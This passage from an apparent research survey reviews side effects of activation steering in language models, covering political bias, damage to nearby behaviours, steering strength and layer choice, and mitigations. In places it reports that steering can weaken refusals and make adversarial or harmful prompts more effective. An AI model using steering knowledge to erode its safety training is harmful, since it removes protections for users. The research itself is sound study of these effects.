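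Political content in the training data could explain this, but Fulay and colleagues removed the political examples they found before training (about 2 per cent of the misconceptions collection and less than 1 per cent of the others). They also tested whether style could be responsible. For example, a reward model could learn to penalise the word "not" if it were more common in both false statements and right-leaning ones. They trained a simple model that uses only short sequences of words, and its political preferences resembled those of the larger models on the machine-written facts but not on the other three collections. Style is therefore a likely explanation for the machine-written facts, though the simple model couldn't detect subtler differences in style.

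The political statements could also be the cause. GPT-3.5 wrote all of them, with instructions to keep each pair similar in style and length. If it still made the left-leaning statements sound more like an encyclopedia, a model trained on encyclopedia facts might prefer them for that reason.

The results by topic don't fit very well with another possible explanation, that the models had learned that the left is more often right about the facts. Overall, the truth-trained models preferred left-leaning statements by 0.050. On climate change, where the scientific evidence favours one side of the main factual dispute, the preference was only slightly larger, at 0.066. It was 0.232 on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values. On taxation and the death penalty, the models preferred the right-leaning statements, by 0.031 and 0.151. Climate change did stand out in ordinary reward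 models trained on human preferences, so the political statements could reveal a strong preference on that topic.

Truth and politics could still be linked more loosely. During their original training, models may learn that reliable sources and left-leaning opinions often appear in similar kinds of text. Training them to prefer true statements could then favour the style and outlook of those sources, including opinions that facts can't settle. This association would be real, but it wouldn't mean the model had learned that the left-leaning opinions are true.

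Later work is only indirectly relevant. *Large Means Left* (2025), which used statements from the German voting-advice tool Wahl-O-Mat, also found that larger models lean further left, and suggests that bias in the training data may be the cause. Its models had not been trained only to recognise truth, as those of Fulay and colleagues had, so the effect of size doesn't depend on that training. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews many studies that found a left-leaning bias, although some found right-leaning answers on particular topics.

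Gemma and Llama's opposite shifts in *SteeringSafety* are only weak evidence against a universal link between truthfulness and left-leaning views. Such a link predicts that steering toward truth would move both models left, but these models were steered toward sticking to a supplied text. Some of the texts contradicted well-known facts, and the models had to answer from them, so the steering partly encouraged repeating falsehoods. Steering toward correct answers from memory would test the link better, but it had almost no effect on accuracy in Gemma and Qwen.

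A more informative experiment would build a vector from true and false statements unrelated to politics, then measure its effect on both political claims of fact, such as how much a tax cut reduced revenue, and political value judgments, such as whether the rich deserve their wealth. If the vector changed only the answers about facts, the political shift would follow from what the model represents as true about the world. If it changed both equally, the shift would more likely come from an association with certain kinds of text.

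### Damage close to the target

Goyal and Daumé show why a steered model can pass the usual checks and still have got worse at something closely related to the target. They test general ability, related behaviours under normal conditions, and whether those behaviours survive misleading or adversarial input, which they call robust specificity. Of the 12 earlier works on steering they looked at, eight had checked fluency or general ability, two had at least partly checked a related behaviour, and none had checked whether that behaviour was robust.

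One experiment steered models to trust a supplied text over their own memory. For example, a model asked who won the 1994 American college basketball championship may remember that Arkansas did. If the text says that Duke won it, the steered model should answer "Duke". It should still answer "Arkansas" if there is no text, or if the text doesn't answer the question because it says only that Kentucky won in 1996.

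The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B with a mean-difference vector.

| Test | Unsteered accuracy | Steered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from a text that contradicts memory (target) | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| General knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| School mathematics | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Answers from memory, with no text | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Answers from memory, with an irrelevant text | 0.46 | 0.25 |

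The last row shows that the steered model used texts it should have ignored, although the first four rows look like a success and fluency didn't fall. Accuracy on this test fell by 0.10 to 0.25 in all four models with all five steering methods. Gemma started at only 0.14 and was left with almost no correct answers. Accuracy fell even though the training examples for the vectors had included questions with no text, to protect the model's memory.

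Goyal and Daumé found the same pattern when they steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests. The models still refused most plainly harmful requests, but adversarial prompts became more effective. Disguised harmful requests produce activations similar to those of harmless ones, so a vector that makes a model more willing to answer harmless requests also affects the disguised ones.

A similar test for a political vector would start with facts close to the target. If a developer steers a model to argue for lower taxes, the model should still state the current top rate of income tax correctly, even when the user has pasted in a partisan article with the wrong figure. A knowledge exam on chemistry and law would be a poor test of this, because the vector is most likely to cause errors about politically useful facts.

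### What a bias score can hide

Even a test of the target behaviour can mislead if it combines different changes in one number. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (Raedler, Li and colleagues) compared steering against social stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype. The aggregate scores hid this difference.

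Suppose, for example, that a model completes 100 sentences, with 40 stereotyped endings, 40 that go against the stereotype and 20 that are irrelevant. A bias score might multiply the share of relevant endings by a measure of balance, which is 1 when stereotyped and anti-stereotyped endings are equally common. The model would score 0.8. If steering replaces the irrelevant endings with 10 more of each of the other two kinds, the score rises to a perfect 1, although the model now produces more stereotypes.

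Raedler and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning compresses activations into fewer directions, so that unrelated behaviours overlap more and steering becomes less precise. If they are right, results from base models may make steering look more precise than it would be in the fine-tuned chatbots people use.

Political scores, such as the keyword measure that Nadeem and colleagues used, can hide the same kind of change. Counting left-leaning, right-leaning, balanced, irrelevant and refused answers separately, before and after steering, would show whether a model had balanced its arguments or just stopped discussing the issue.

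## How do the layer and the strength of steering change the side effects?

The same vector can leave a model's writing intact at one strength and ruin it at another, and it can shift opinions when applied at one layer but do nothing at a later one. Comparing side effects across studies therefore requires a common measure of strength. Most studies report the coefficient, which is a poor measure, as the mismatch between Anthropic's ±5 and Kim and colleagues' ±30 showed.

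### Relative dose

You can't tell how strong the steering is from the coefficient alone, because it also depends on the length of the activations. These can be many times longer in one model than in another, and they tend to get longer from layer to layer, since each layer adds to the residual stream. Adding a vector of length 2 is a large change to an activation of length 10 but a very small one to an activation of length 200. If the researchers haven't scaled their vector to length one, the coefficient doesn't even give the length of what they added.

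Yu and colleagues dealt with this by measuring how long activations normally are. They ran 10,000 web documents through each model, recorded the last token's activation at every layer, and averaged the lengths. The relative dose is

ρ = α / r̄

where α is the coefficient of a vector of length one and r̄ is the average length at that layer. If r̄ is 50, a dose of 0.2 is a coefficient of 10. For a push perpendicular to the activation, Pythagoras's theorem gives the result:

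new length = √(50² + 10²) ≈ 51

angle = arctan(10/50) ≈ 11°

At a dose of 0.2, a push at right angles to the activation is 20 per cent as long as the activation, and it turns the activation by about 11 degrees and lengthens it by 2 per cent. A dose of 0.4 turns it by about 22 degrees and lengthens it by 8 per cent. A push in the activation's own direction would lengthen it by the full 20 or 40 per cent without turning it. The turn usually matters more than the change in length, because each layer rescales the activations it reads to a standard size.

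Steering of the same strength can be a very different intervention depending on how many tokens it is applied to. Yu and colleagues steer only the last token of the prompt and read the answer immediately, while Kim and colleagues steer at every token the model writes. In a 300-token essay, this means steering 300 times, and each word that changes becomes part of the text the model continues. A strength that does no harm on a questionnaire might therefore ruin an essay.

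### What a knowledge exam can detect

To find out how strongly they could steer the models without damaging them, Yu and colleagues tested 11 of their 14 models on 2,000 questions from the MMLU knowledge exam. At steering strengths up to 0.2 in either direction, no model lost more than 2.25 percentage points, and nine lost less than one. The table shows the changes for eight of the models, in percentage points.

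| Model | Steered layer | Unsteered accuracy (%) | Dose −0.4 | Dose −0.2 | Dose +0.2 | Dose +0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 31 | 56.40 | −4.65 | −1.85 | −2.25 | −4.35 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 11 | 57.65 | −0.90 | −0.15 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 18 | 68.90 | −5.20 | −2.15 | +0.05 | −1.30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 3 | 70.40 | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
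| Llama-3.1 8B, base | 14 | 60.25 | −0.65 | −0.15 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 14 | 62.90 | −2.85 | −0.60 | −0.30 | −0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 25 | 76.65 | −1.25 | −0.90 | +0.35 | −0.80 |
| Qwen3 30B, instruction-tuned | 24 | 26.45 | +0.25 | +0.85 | −0.80 | +0.45 |

The other three models, which are instruction-tuned and have 14 to 70 billion weights, lost at most 0.3 points at any dose. The Qwen3 result is uninformative because the model already scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, so its score could hardly fall further. The loss also depends on the direction of the push. The small Qwen2.5 base model lost 5.2 points when pushed one way at 0.4 and only 1.3 when pushed the other way.

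Yu and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models withstand steering better than base models. But they steered each model at the layer where its moral scores responded best, and these layers were often far apart, such as the last layer for the Mistral base model and layer 11 for its instruction-tuned version. They used the same layer only for the two small Llama models, and there the instruction-tuned version lost more. The difference in layers could therefore explain much of the apparent benefit of instruction tuning.

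The exam also can't show changes in fluency or tone, because Yu and colleagues compared the probabilities of the letters A to D after a single pass through the model instead of having it write text. They acknowledge that they did not comprehensively measure refusals, bias or toxicity. Their limit of 0.2 is reasonable for questionnaires, which they scored the same way, but there is little reason to trust it for a chatbot.

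### Coherence and relevance

The side effects look worse in written answers. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025), another version of *What Can We Actually Steer?*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 on the intended trait, coherence and relevance to the question. The trait score usually rose up to a low or moderate coefficient and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell from the start and approached zero at high coefficients.

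Steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance, while prompting for the same behaviours gave 78.6 and 82.4 in the two models tested. Steered models often abandoned the user's question and turned to the steered trait. The average may understate how relevant steered answers can be, since it covers all the trials and could include coefficients well past the peak. But relevance was already falling while the trait score was still rising, so even a well-chosen coefficient reduces relevance somewhat.

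Some of the damage to the text at high coefficients seems to come from noise in the vector. For one behaviour, speaking as a vegan, Bas and Novak built vectors from different numbers of examples, and found that vectors built from more examples could be used at higher coefficients before the text collapsed. With a small sample, accidental features of the examples remain in the average, and a larger coefficient amplifies them along with the trait.

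### Why some effects rise and then fall

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive the shape of these curves from a simplified language model. In this model, steering multiplies the probability of each possible next word by a factor and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one:

p′(w) ∝ p(w) × e^(αM(w))

M(w) measures how much more likely the word w is after texts that express the target concept than after the contrasting texts, on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a model is writing about taxes and has three possible next words. For a conservative vector, suppose M is 0 for "revenue", 1 for "family" and 2 for "socialism".

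| α | "revenue" (%) | "family" (%) | "socialism" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 42.6 | 31.5 | 25.9 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 13.8 | 83.7 |

As steering gets stronger, "family" becomes more likely and then less likely, because a word gains probability only while its M is above the average for the words the model would choose at that strength. As "socialism" takes over, that average rises above 1 and "family" starts to decline. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that in their model, words outside the target concept peak before words that belong to it. In their experiments with 11 real models, most of the words they tracked rose and then fell, while a few kept rising.

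Side effects on vocabulary therefore don't necessarily grow with steering strength. Loosely related words may be most common at the moderate strengths people would use in practice, and a test at high strength could miss them. The strength at which these words peak also depends on the prompt. If "socialism" were already likely before steering, "family" would become less likely as soon as steering began.

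At very high strength, the vector outweighs everything else in the residual stream, and the probabilities of the next word stop depending on the prompt. The model would then respond to every question on a political questionnaire in the same way, so the results would reflect only the vector. The most likely words in this range aren't always the expected ones. At a coefficient of 200, the top ten could include "religious" under an optimism vector and "spiritual" under a vector for lying. Evidently, a vector for tone can bring in subjects with moral associations.

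Taimeskhanov and colleagues also derive how much a weak push harms a model's predictions. If the model already predicts text as well as it can, any small change makes its predictions worse, and the increase in loss grows with the square of the coefficient. Halving a small push therefore roughly halves its effect on the target but cuts the general damage to about a quarter. In tests on a million tokens of web text, the loss followed a U-shaped curve around a coefficient of zero and levelled off at high strengths. Weak steering thus does comparatively little damage on average across all kinds of text, but that average could stay low while the model got much worse on one subject.

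### When the judge is too generous

Bas and Novak found that the target trait eventually declines as steering gets stronger, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues mostly found an S-shaped curve that rises and levels off. Much of this difference probably comes from how the judges scored the text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues told their judge model to count a concept as present if the text contained any word linked to it, even if the text made no sense, so a string of cheerful words would count as joy. Bas and Novak's judge used a detailed description of each trait, so incoherent text could score poorly.

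The generous instruction also produced a false effect when the team steered Gemma 3 1B toward evil. The score rose early, dipped and rose again, but the early texts contained words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. The early rise shrank substantially when the team gave the judge examples of sad or gloomy text that should not count as evil.

Judges of political stance could easily make the same mistake. If a vector makes a model mention churches and farms, a judge might label the text conservative although it takes no conservative position. The researcher would then count a change in subject matter, which is a side effect, as a successful change in stance. The error would be largest at moderate steering strengths, where loosely related words are most common. Asking the judge which policy the text supports, separately from whether it sounds conservative, would help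 expose the error.

### Early, middle and late layers

Early layers mostly process wording, grammar and nearby context. Steering them changes the model's activations before it has processed much of the question's meaning, and many later layers can then transform that change. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that steering early layers more often favoured words unrelated to the target, while steering middle or late layers favoured words closer to it.

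Steering a late layer can still make certain words more likely, but it is less likely to change how the model interprets the question or what it argues, because little computation remains after that layer. This might be why steering late layers did not change the slant of essays in Kim and colleagues' experiment. A middle layer is often a good compromise, because the model has already represented the subject and can still build an answer from the altered activation.

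The best depth differs between model families. Yu and colleagues compared sparse features with their moral vectors at every fourth layer. In the small Llama models, the match was closest at layers 15 to 19 of 32. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it was high at layer 3, fell in the middle layers and peaked at layer 23. A better layer also doesn't necessarily give a more specific vector, since Xu and Sun's ethical vectors shared a large component at every layer.

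Even equal relative doses may not be comparable across layers. Suppose activations have an average length of 10 at an early layer and 100 at a late one. A relative dose of 0.2 is then a push of 2 units at the early layer and 20 at the late one. If the early push reaches the late layer unchanged, it is only 2 per cent of the average activation length there. But it may also change what the layers in between compute, so its final effect could be much larger or smaller than this. A researcher who finds fewer side effects at an early layer should check whether the push also had less effect on the target.

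In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) reproduced Anthropic's basic steering results in Llama 3.1 using publicly available sparse features, but the effects were similarly sensitive to the layer, the strength and the context. A side effect measured with one feature at one layer of one model is therefore weak evidence about steering that concept in general.

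### How the choice of layer biases the results

Many studies try several layers and report the one that moves the target most. This can make the side effects look smaller, relative to the intended effect, than they really are. The chosen layer's result is partly luck, so its effect on the target is likely to be smaller on new questions. Its side effects are not inflated in the same way, because the layer wasn't chosen for them.

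The bias can also go the other way. Suppose that steering at layer 12 raises a model's care score by 0.5 and its authority score by 0.4, while steering at layer 16 raises them by 0.4 and 0.1. A researcher who looks only at care picks layer 12 and finds that authority moves almost as much, even though the vector at layer 16 is fairly specific to care. Layer 12 may have the strongest effect only because steering there changes every answer, for example by making high ratings more likely.

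The choice of layer also depends on whether strength is measured by coefficient or by dose, which is the coefficient divided by the layer's average activation length. Yu and colleagues picked the layer with the steepest response per unit of coefficient, because measuring per unit of dose favours late layers, where activations are longer. Their reason is sound, but their rule favours layers with short activations, where one unit of coefficient is a larger dose. Suppose a score rises by 0.05 per unit of coefficient at a layer with average length 20, and by 0.02 at a layer with average length 100. The first layer has the steeper response per unit of coefficient, but the slopes per unit of dose are 0.05 × 20 = 1 and 0.02 × 100 = 2, so the second is steeper by that measure.

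Researchers could choose the layer with one set of questions and measure all effects with another. They could also report side effects at several layers, adjusting the strength so that the intended effect is the same size at each. Bas and Novak avoided selecting a layer for each behaviour by using layer 15 throughout, but that layer may have worked less well for some behaviours than for others.

### Why one vector pushes some prompts the wrong way

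Even at a fixed layer and strength, the effect of steering varies between prompts. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-2-7B-chat with vectors for 36 behaviours and attitudes, including views on politics and ethics. Each question had two possible answers, and the team measured how steering changed the model's preference between them. The average shift was in the intended direction, but for about a third of the questions the preference moved the opposite way. This share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets.

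If 50 per cent of a vector's shifts go the wrong way, its direction is no more consistent than chance. A shift the wrong way doesn't necessarily change the answer, since a model could move from strong to slightly weaker agreement. The averages also combine political and ethical views with other behaviours, so they don't show how reliable a political vector would be.

Braun's (2025) thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, traces this result to disagreement among the examples. The steering vector is the average of the differences in activations between contrasting answers, and it represents them well if they point in similar directions. Otherwise they partly cancel, and for some prompts the vector may point away from the change that would produce the desired answer. Competition between words, as in the "family" example, can't explain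 the result, because the measure compares only the two answers.

Individual differences were about twice as long as their average in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones, where they cancelled out more when averaged. If the differences within a dataset were equally long, their average cosine with the steering vector would be about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 in the least steerable. Datasets whose differences pointed in more similar directions had larger average effects and fewer shifts the wrong way. Steering was also more reliable when the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped less along the steering direction.

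Less steerable behaviours might still have a good direction that averaging fails to find. Braun reports that other methods found directions that completely separated the two kinds of answer, even in a less steerable dataset. This is weak evidence, because the methods fitted those directions to the same 1,000 activations that the directions separated. Some direction will nearly always separate 1,000 points in a space of 4,096 dimensions, whatever their labels.

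Braun and colleagues tried seven ways of writing the contrasting prompts used to build a steering vector, with and without instructions, worked examples and a prefilled answer. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but no method was clearly more reliable than the others. They did not measure whether the vectors differed in their side effects.

Political labels seem especially prone to this kind of disagreement. A "conservative" answer may appeal to religious duty on abortion, individual freedom on taxes, and public order on policing. A vector averaged over all three could make a model more conservative about policing but less conservative about drug laws, where freedom and order favor different policies. The average score would hide this difference and could hide side effects too. If steering raises trust in science by 10 points on half the prompts and lowers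 it by 10 on the other half, the average side effect is zero even though every answer has changed.

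## Can side effects be predicted or removed?

Ong and colleagues made the most thorough attempt so far to predict side effects, starting by measuring thousands of them. They listed 67 behaviours that matter in a chatbot, such as asking clarifying questions, giving examples, showing empathy and refusing borderline requests, and built a mean-difference vector for each from about 50 pairs of prompts. In Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were built for, as did 47 in Qwen2.5-7B. They steered with these vectors and recorded the results in a matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each of the 67 measured ones.

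Take the cell for the effect of steering toward thoroughness on humour. The team first found the widest range of coefficients that left the text fluent and free of repetition. They picked five evenly spaced coefficients from that range and generated four answers at each one, for each of 96 prompts. The prompts ranged from vague requests to coding, emotional support and borderline harmful questions. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, rated the humour of every answer from 1 to 4. For each prompt, the team fitted a straight line to the ratings as the coefficient rose. The value of the cell is

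effect = (average slope over the 96 prompts) × (width of the coefficient range)

If humour rose by 2 points per unit of coefficient and the range ran from −0.05 to 0.05, the effect would be 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 points.

Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs showed an effect too consistent to be chance, even after a correction for the number of tests. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random vectors moved scores by only about 0.007 points at 7.5 times the usual strength, though the team checked this in just six cells. The effects are measured from the strongest steering away from a behaviour to the strongest steering toward it, so steering in one direction from an unsteered model would produce roughly half the change. Some effects were much larger than the median. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward clear explanations of policy raised the score for initiative by 1.09 points.

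One pattern accounted for about 64 per cent of the variance in the matrix. Vectors that made a model offer more examples, explanations and suggestions also made it less terse, and vice versa. When the judge rated unsteered answers, the strongest pattern explained no more than 10 per cent of the variance, so overlap between the 67 definitions can't fully explain the 64 per cent.

None of the 67 behaviours is a political opinion or a moral value. The closest are empathy, refusal and pushing back on a user's false premise. So we can't use the percentages to estimate how often a vector for lower taxes would change a model's views on immigration. The pattern of elaboration and terseness seems more likely to carry over to political or moral steering, because any vector might change how much a model writes, and Kim and colleagues' leftward essays were much longer on two issues. But in the two Gemma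 models, most of the effects on safety behaviours fell outside this pattern, and effects on opinions might too.

The scores also depend heavily on one judge model. A second model largely agreed with it, but when one of the researchers rated 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the researcher and the judge agreed well on only four.

### Why cosine fails as a predictor

As in the earlier example of stance and sentiment, cosine similarity predicts that two behaviours will affect each other in the same way. But Ong and colleagues found that in 18 to 26 per cent of the pairs that affected each other, the two effects had opposite signs. Steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made it more open about its uncertainty, but steering it toward openness about uncertainty made it less thorough. This is plausible, since a thorough answer usually mentions doubts, while an answer focused on doubts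 may cover less ground.

Steering one trait can also change a second even when steering the second barely changes the first. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steering a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model toward toxicity made its summaries more negative, but steering sentiment hardly changed their toxicity. This may be because insults are nearly always negative, while bad news is rarely insulting.

Asymmetry explains only part of cosine similarity's failure to predict side effects. Any symmetric measure must get one sign wrong in each pair whose two effects have opposite signs, but these errors make up only 9 to 13 per cent of the effects among mutually affecting pairs, so a good symmetric measure could still be useful. Cosine similarity explained only 1 per cent of the variation in effects in Gemma-3-12B, 6 per cent in Gemma-3-4B and 19 per cent in Qwen, so most of its failure must have other causes,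 such as how later layers process the push.

A common safety check is to compute the cosine between a new steering vector and a refusal vector and treat a low value as reassuring. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between that cosine and the measured effect on refusal, so a political vector could be perpendicular to the refusal vector and still weaken refusals.

### Forecasting from unsteered text

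Ong and colleagues' own forecast treats the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour differently. It works as follows.

1. The unsteered model writes between about 1,300 and 2,000 answers. The researcher records the activations at the layer where steering would take place and at another layer four or five layers later.
2. A judge rates the answers for all 67 behaviours. For each behaviour, the researcher fits a probe r that predicts the rating from the later activation.
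3. A regression finds the matrix W that best predicts the later activation from the earlier one.
4. For a steering vector v, the researcher computes Wv, which estimates how the push will look when it reaches the later layer, and then reads it with the probe for each behaviour.

The predicted effect of steering A on behaviour B is

r_B · (W v_A)

A positive result means more of B, and a negative result means less. Suppose activations have only two numbers and W leaves them unchanged. Let v_A = (1, 0), v_B = (0, 1), r_A = (1, −0.5) and r_B = (0.5, 1). The predicted effect of A on B is 0.5 and that of B on A is −0.5, although the cosine between v_A and v_B is zero.

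The method takes little compute because it never steers the model. Measuring the full matrix by steering took about 128,000 answers per model, and Kang and colleagues' causal graphs of values also depended on steering.

For the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right in 68 per cent of cases in Gemma-3-4B, 78 per cent in Gemma-3-12B and 71 per cent in Qwen. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50 to 58 per cent of the time. Cosine similarity did almost as well on its own top tenth, at 66, 75 and 67 per cent, and the differences could be due to chance. The method had a clearer advantage in ranking the effects of a new vector, where its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured effects, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. It can also forecast effects on behaviours for which nobody has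 a working steering vector.

These predictions could help a developer decide what to test first, but they are too weak to show that a vector is safe. The top tenth of predictions included only about a fifth of the largest measured effects. The ranking results also leave out up to 30 of the 67 behaviours because the probes couldn't recognise them reliably. The probes seem to be the weakest part of the method, since replacing Wv with the actual change in activations under steering clearly improved the ranking in only one of the three models.

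To apply the method to politics, a researcher would need a probe for each opinion. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that such probes are feasible, but they would be less accurate for opinions that go together in the training text. If most texts against abortion are also against immigration, a probe for views on immigration may partly measure views on abortion. It would then predict a side effect whether or not steering produces one. Texts by people who hold only one of these views would help to separate them.

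The side effects of steering sparse autoencoder features can also be predicted to some extent. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered 300 features in each of four models and measured how consistent each feature's effect was and how much it disturbed other features. Simple statistics collected before steering predicted both. The most useful statistic in GPT-2-small was how many other features pointed in similar directions, while in Pythia-70M it was a feature's direct influence on the next word. A rule learned on one model may therefore fail on another. Duan measured only internal features and next-word probabilities, so the results don't show what a reader would notice.

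### Subtracting the overlap

If a developer knows which side effect to avoid, an obvious remedy is to remove it from the vector. Take the stance direction s and sentiment direction m again, both of length one and with a cosine of 0.3. Subtracting the overlap gives

s′ = s − 0.3m

m·s′ = 0.3 − 0.3 = 0

s·s′ = 1 − 0.3² = 0.91

A push of 4s′ leaves the sentiment reading unchanged and raises the stance reading by 3.64 instead of 4, so 91 per cent of the stance push remains. Restoring the full 4 takes a push only about 5 per cent longer than the original. The loss grows steeply as the stance and sentiment directions overlap more. At a cosine of 0.87, only 24 per cent of the push would remain, and restoring it would take a push about twice as long as the original, which would do more general damage to the text. Xu and Sun met an extreme form of this problem when they discarded the large component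 that their ethical vectors shared.

Even after the subtraction, sentiment may change later in the model. In Ong and colleagues' notation, the later sentiment reading changes by r·(Ws′), which can be nonzero even when m·s′ is zero. A developer could instead make the vector perpendicular to Wᵀr, the direction that the map converts into later sentiment, but this would work only as well as the map and the probe do. The stance can also change sentiment through the text itself. A model that opposes a policy will probably describe the policy's harms, and those negative words will influence the words that follow. No subtraction at one layer can prevent this, and a user may not want to prevent it.

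In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) tested the remedy on five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They made the five vectors exactly perpendicular and steered Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B with each one in both directions. On a five-point scale, the largest side effect of steering each trait averaged 3.1 points in Llama and 2.6 in Ministral with the original vectors, and still averaged 2.9 and 2.2 with the perpendicular ones. In Llama, steering toward openness changed neuroticism by 3.0 points and openness itself by 2.9.

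Fluency also fell. For high openness in Llama, it dropped from 5.0 to about 4.4, although the 5.0 comes from the group's earlier work. Bhandari and colleagues suspect that the subtraction removes something the traits share that fluent text needs. Part of the remaining side effect could come from the scoring, because GPT-4o-mini scored all five traits and may have rated text as less neurotic simply because it sounded curious and cheerful.

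Other results are more encouraging. In *PERSONA* (2026), a vector for nervousness also made a model more careless, but this side effect was only 18 per cent as large as the intended one, even without any subtraction. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that models steered with cleaned vectors were less vulnerable to harmful requests than models steered with the original vectors, and that the cleaned vectors mostly kept their intended effects. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *STR* that retraining part of the steered layer can also protect refusals. These last two methods protect a behaviour that the researchers chose in advance, so they would not protect a model's views on gun control, for example, unless researchers included those views.

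A more general approach is to avoid disturbing whatever the model uses most. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, look for the new activation h′ that reaches a chosen alignment with the target at the lowest cost, where

cost = (h′ − h)ᵀ Σ (h′ − h)

and Σ is the average of hhᵀ over activations from ordinary text. Moving along a direction in which activations are usually large therefore costs more than moving the same distance along a quiet one. In their experiments, this did less damage to unrelated tasks than adding a vector with similar success on the target. But a direction that matters only when someone asks about abortion would contribute little to an average over ordinary text, so the method might leave it exposed. Calculating Σ from political text could help.

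### Steering several traits at once

A developer might also try to keep a second trait from changing by steering it too. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, give the example of a psychotherapy chatbot, which should be warm without being sycophantic. They describe the relevant part of an activation as a mixture of the trait vectors and set the amount of each trait separately. Their method still moves the activation along the original, overlapping vectors, but it changes how the distance along each one is calculated.

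Ordinary steering against sycophancy lowered the sycophancy score from 85 to 46, but it also lowered warmth from 61.5 to 26.5. Adding a warmth vector raised warmth only to 30, with sycophancy at 51.5. At the same sycophancy score, the new method raised warmth to 43, still well below the unsteered model's 61.5. Ogasawara and colleagues note that their data contained hardly any examples that were warm but not sycophantic. A political vector could have the same problem if nearly all the texts on one side of an issue are angry.

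The team also measured how much the score for one trait varied as they changed the strength of another. In Llama-2-7B-chat, this interference fell by nearly half, from 1.508 to 0.827, across pairs of traits whose vectors overlapped strongly. Removing the overlap probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because interference also fell by more than 60 per cent for wealth-seeking and short-sightedness, whose vectors were already almost perpendicular. Much of the improvement seems to come from setting a trait to a fixed level instead of pushing it by a fixed amount.

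### Steering only when a condition is met

Conditional steering leaves the vector unchanged and limits when it applies. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) shows how much this can reduce side effects. It compares turning up a refusal feature on every prompt with turning it up only on prompts that a classifier marked as unsafe.

| Steering | Unsafe prompts refused (%) | Safe prompts refused (%) | Knowledge exam (%) | School mathematics (%) |
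|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| Always | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |
| Only on unsafe prompts | 85.9 | 9.1 | 66.2 | 84.7 |

The condition removed nearly all the damage to other tasks, at a cost of about ten points of the intended effect.

A finer version decides word by word. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, multiply the push by a number g between 0 and 1:

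h′ = h + gαv

A small classifier sets g according to how toxic the current activation looks. The team trained it on 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. For each method, they chose the strength that reduced toxicity most while keeping the losses in fluency and exam accuracy within fixed limits. In Qwen2.5-7B, a mean-difference vector cut toxicity from 29.4 to 14.2 per cent, and the same vector with the classifier cut it to 9.8 per cent. Exam accuracy was 73 per cent in both cases, about one point below the unsteered model. Here the classifier helped by allowing stronger steering for the same damage.

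Conditional steering doesn't always work so well. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, switching off the vector whenever an activation was already similar enough to the target reduced the damage to summaries but usually weakened control. In the benchmark by Siu and colleagues, conditional steering did poorly when the target was social bias.

For a political stance, a condition would mainly protect answers to prompts unrelated to the target. A vector for lower taxes could stay off while the model helps with cooking or mathematics. When a user asks about taxes, the vector turns on, and any change in tone, truthfulness or related opinions will appear in the answer as it would without the condition. A question about whether immigrants pay more in tax than they receive would be difficult to handle because it concerns both taxes and immigration, and the developer wants to change the model's opinion only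 on taxes.

### Adding a prompt

Another way to limit side effects is to combine a weaker push with an instruction. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, shifting the sentiment of Gemma-3-12B's summaries by half a point on a scale from −1 to 1 took a coefficient of about 1.5, but only 0.5 when a prompt asked for the same tone. A weaker push helps because strong ones made models invent facts to suit the tone, such as happy events that the source article didn't mention. Across 13 models, the combination gave the best balance between control and quality at moderate strengths.

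At high strengths, combining the steering vector with a prompt could damage the text more than steering alone did. The combination also overcame safety training more easily. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model became highly toxic at moderate strengths only when the researchers used both together. A developer who tests the vector and the prompt separately could miss this.

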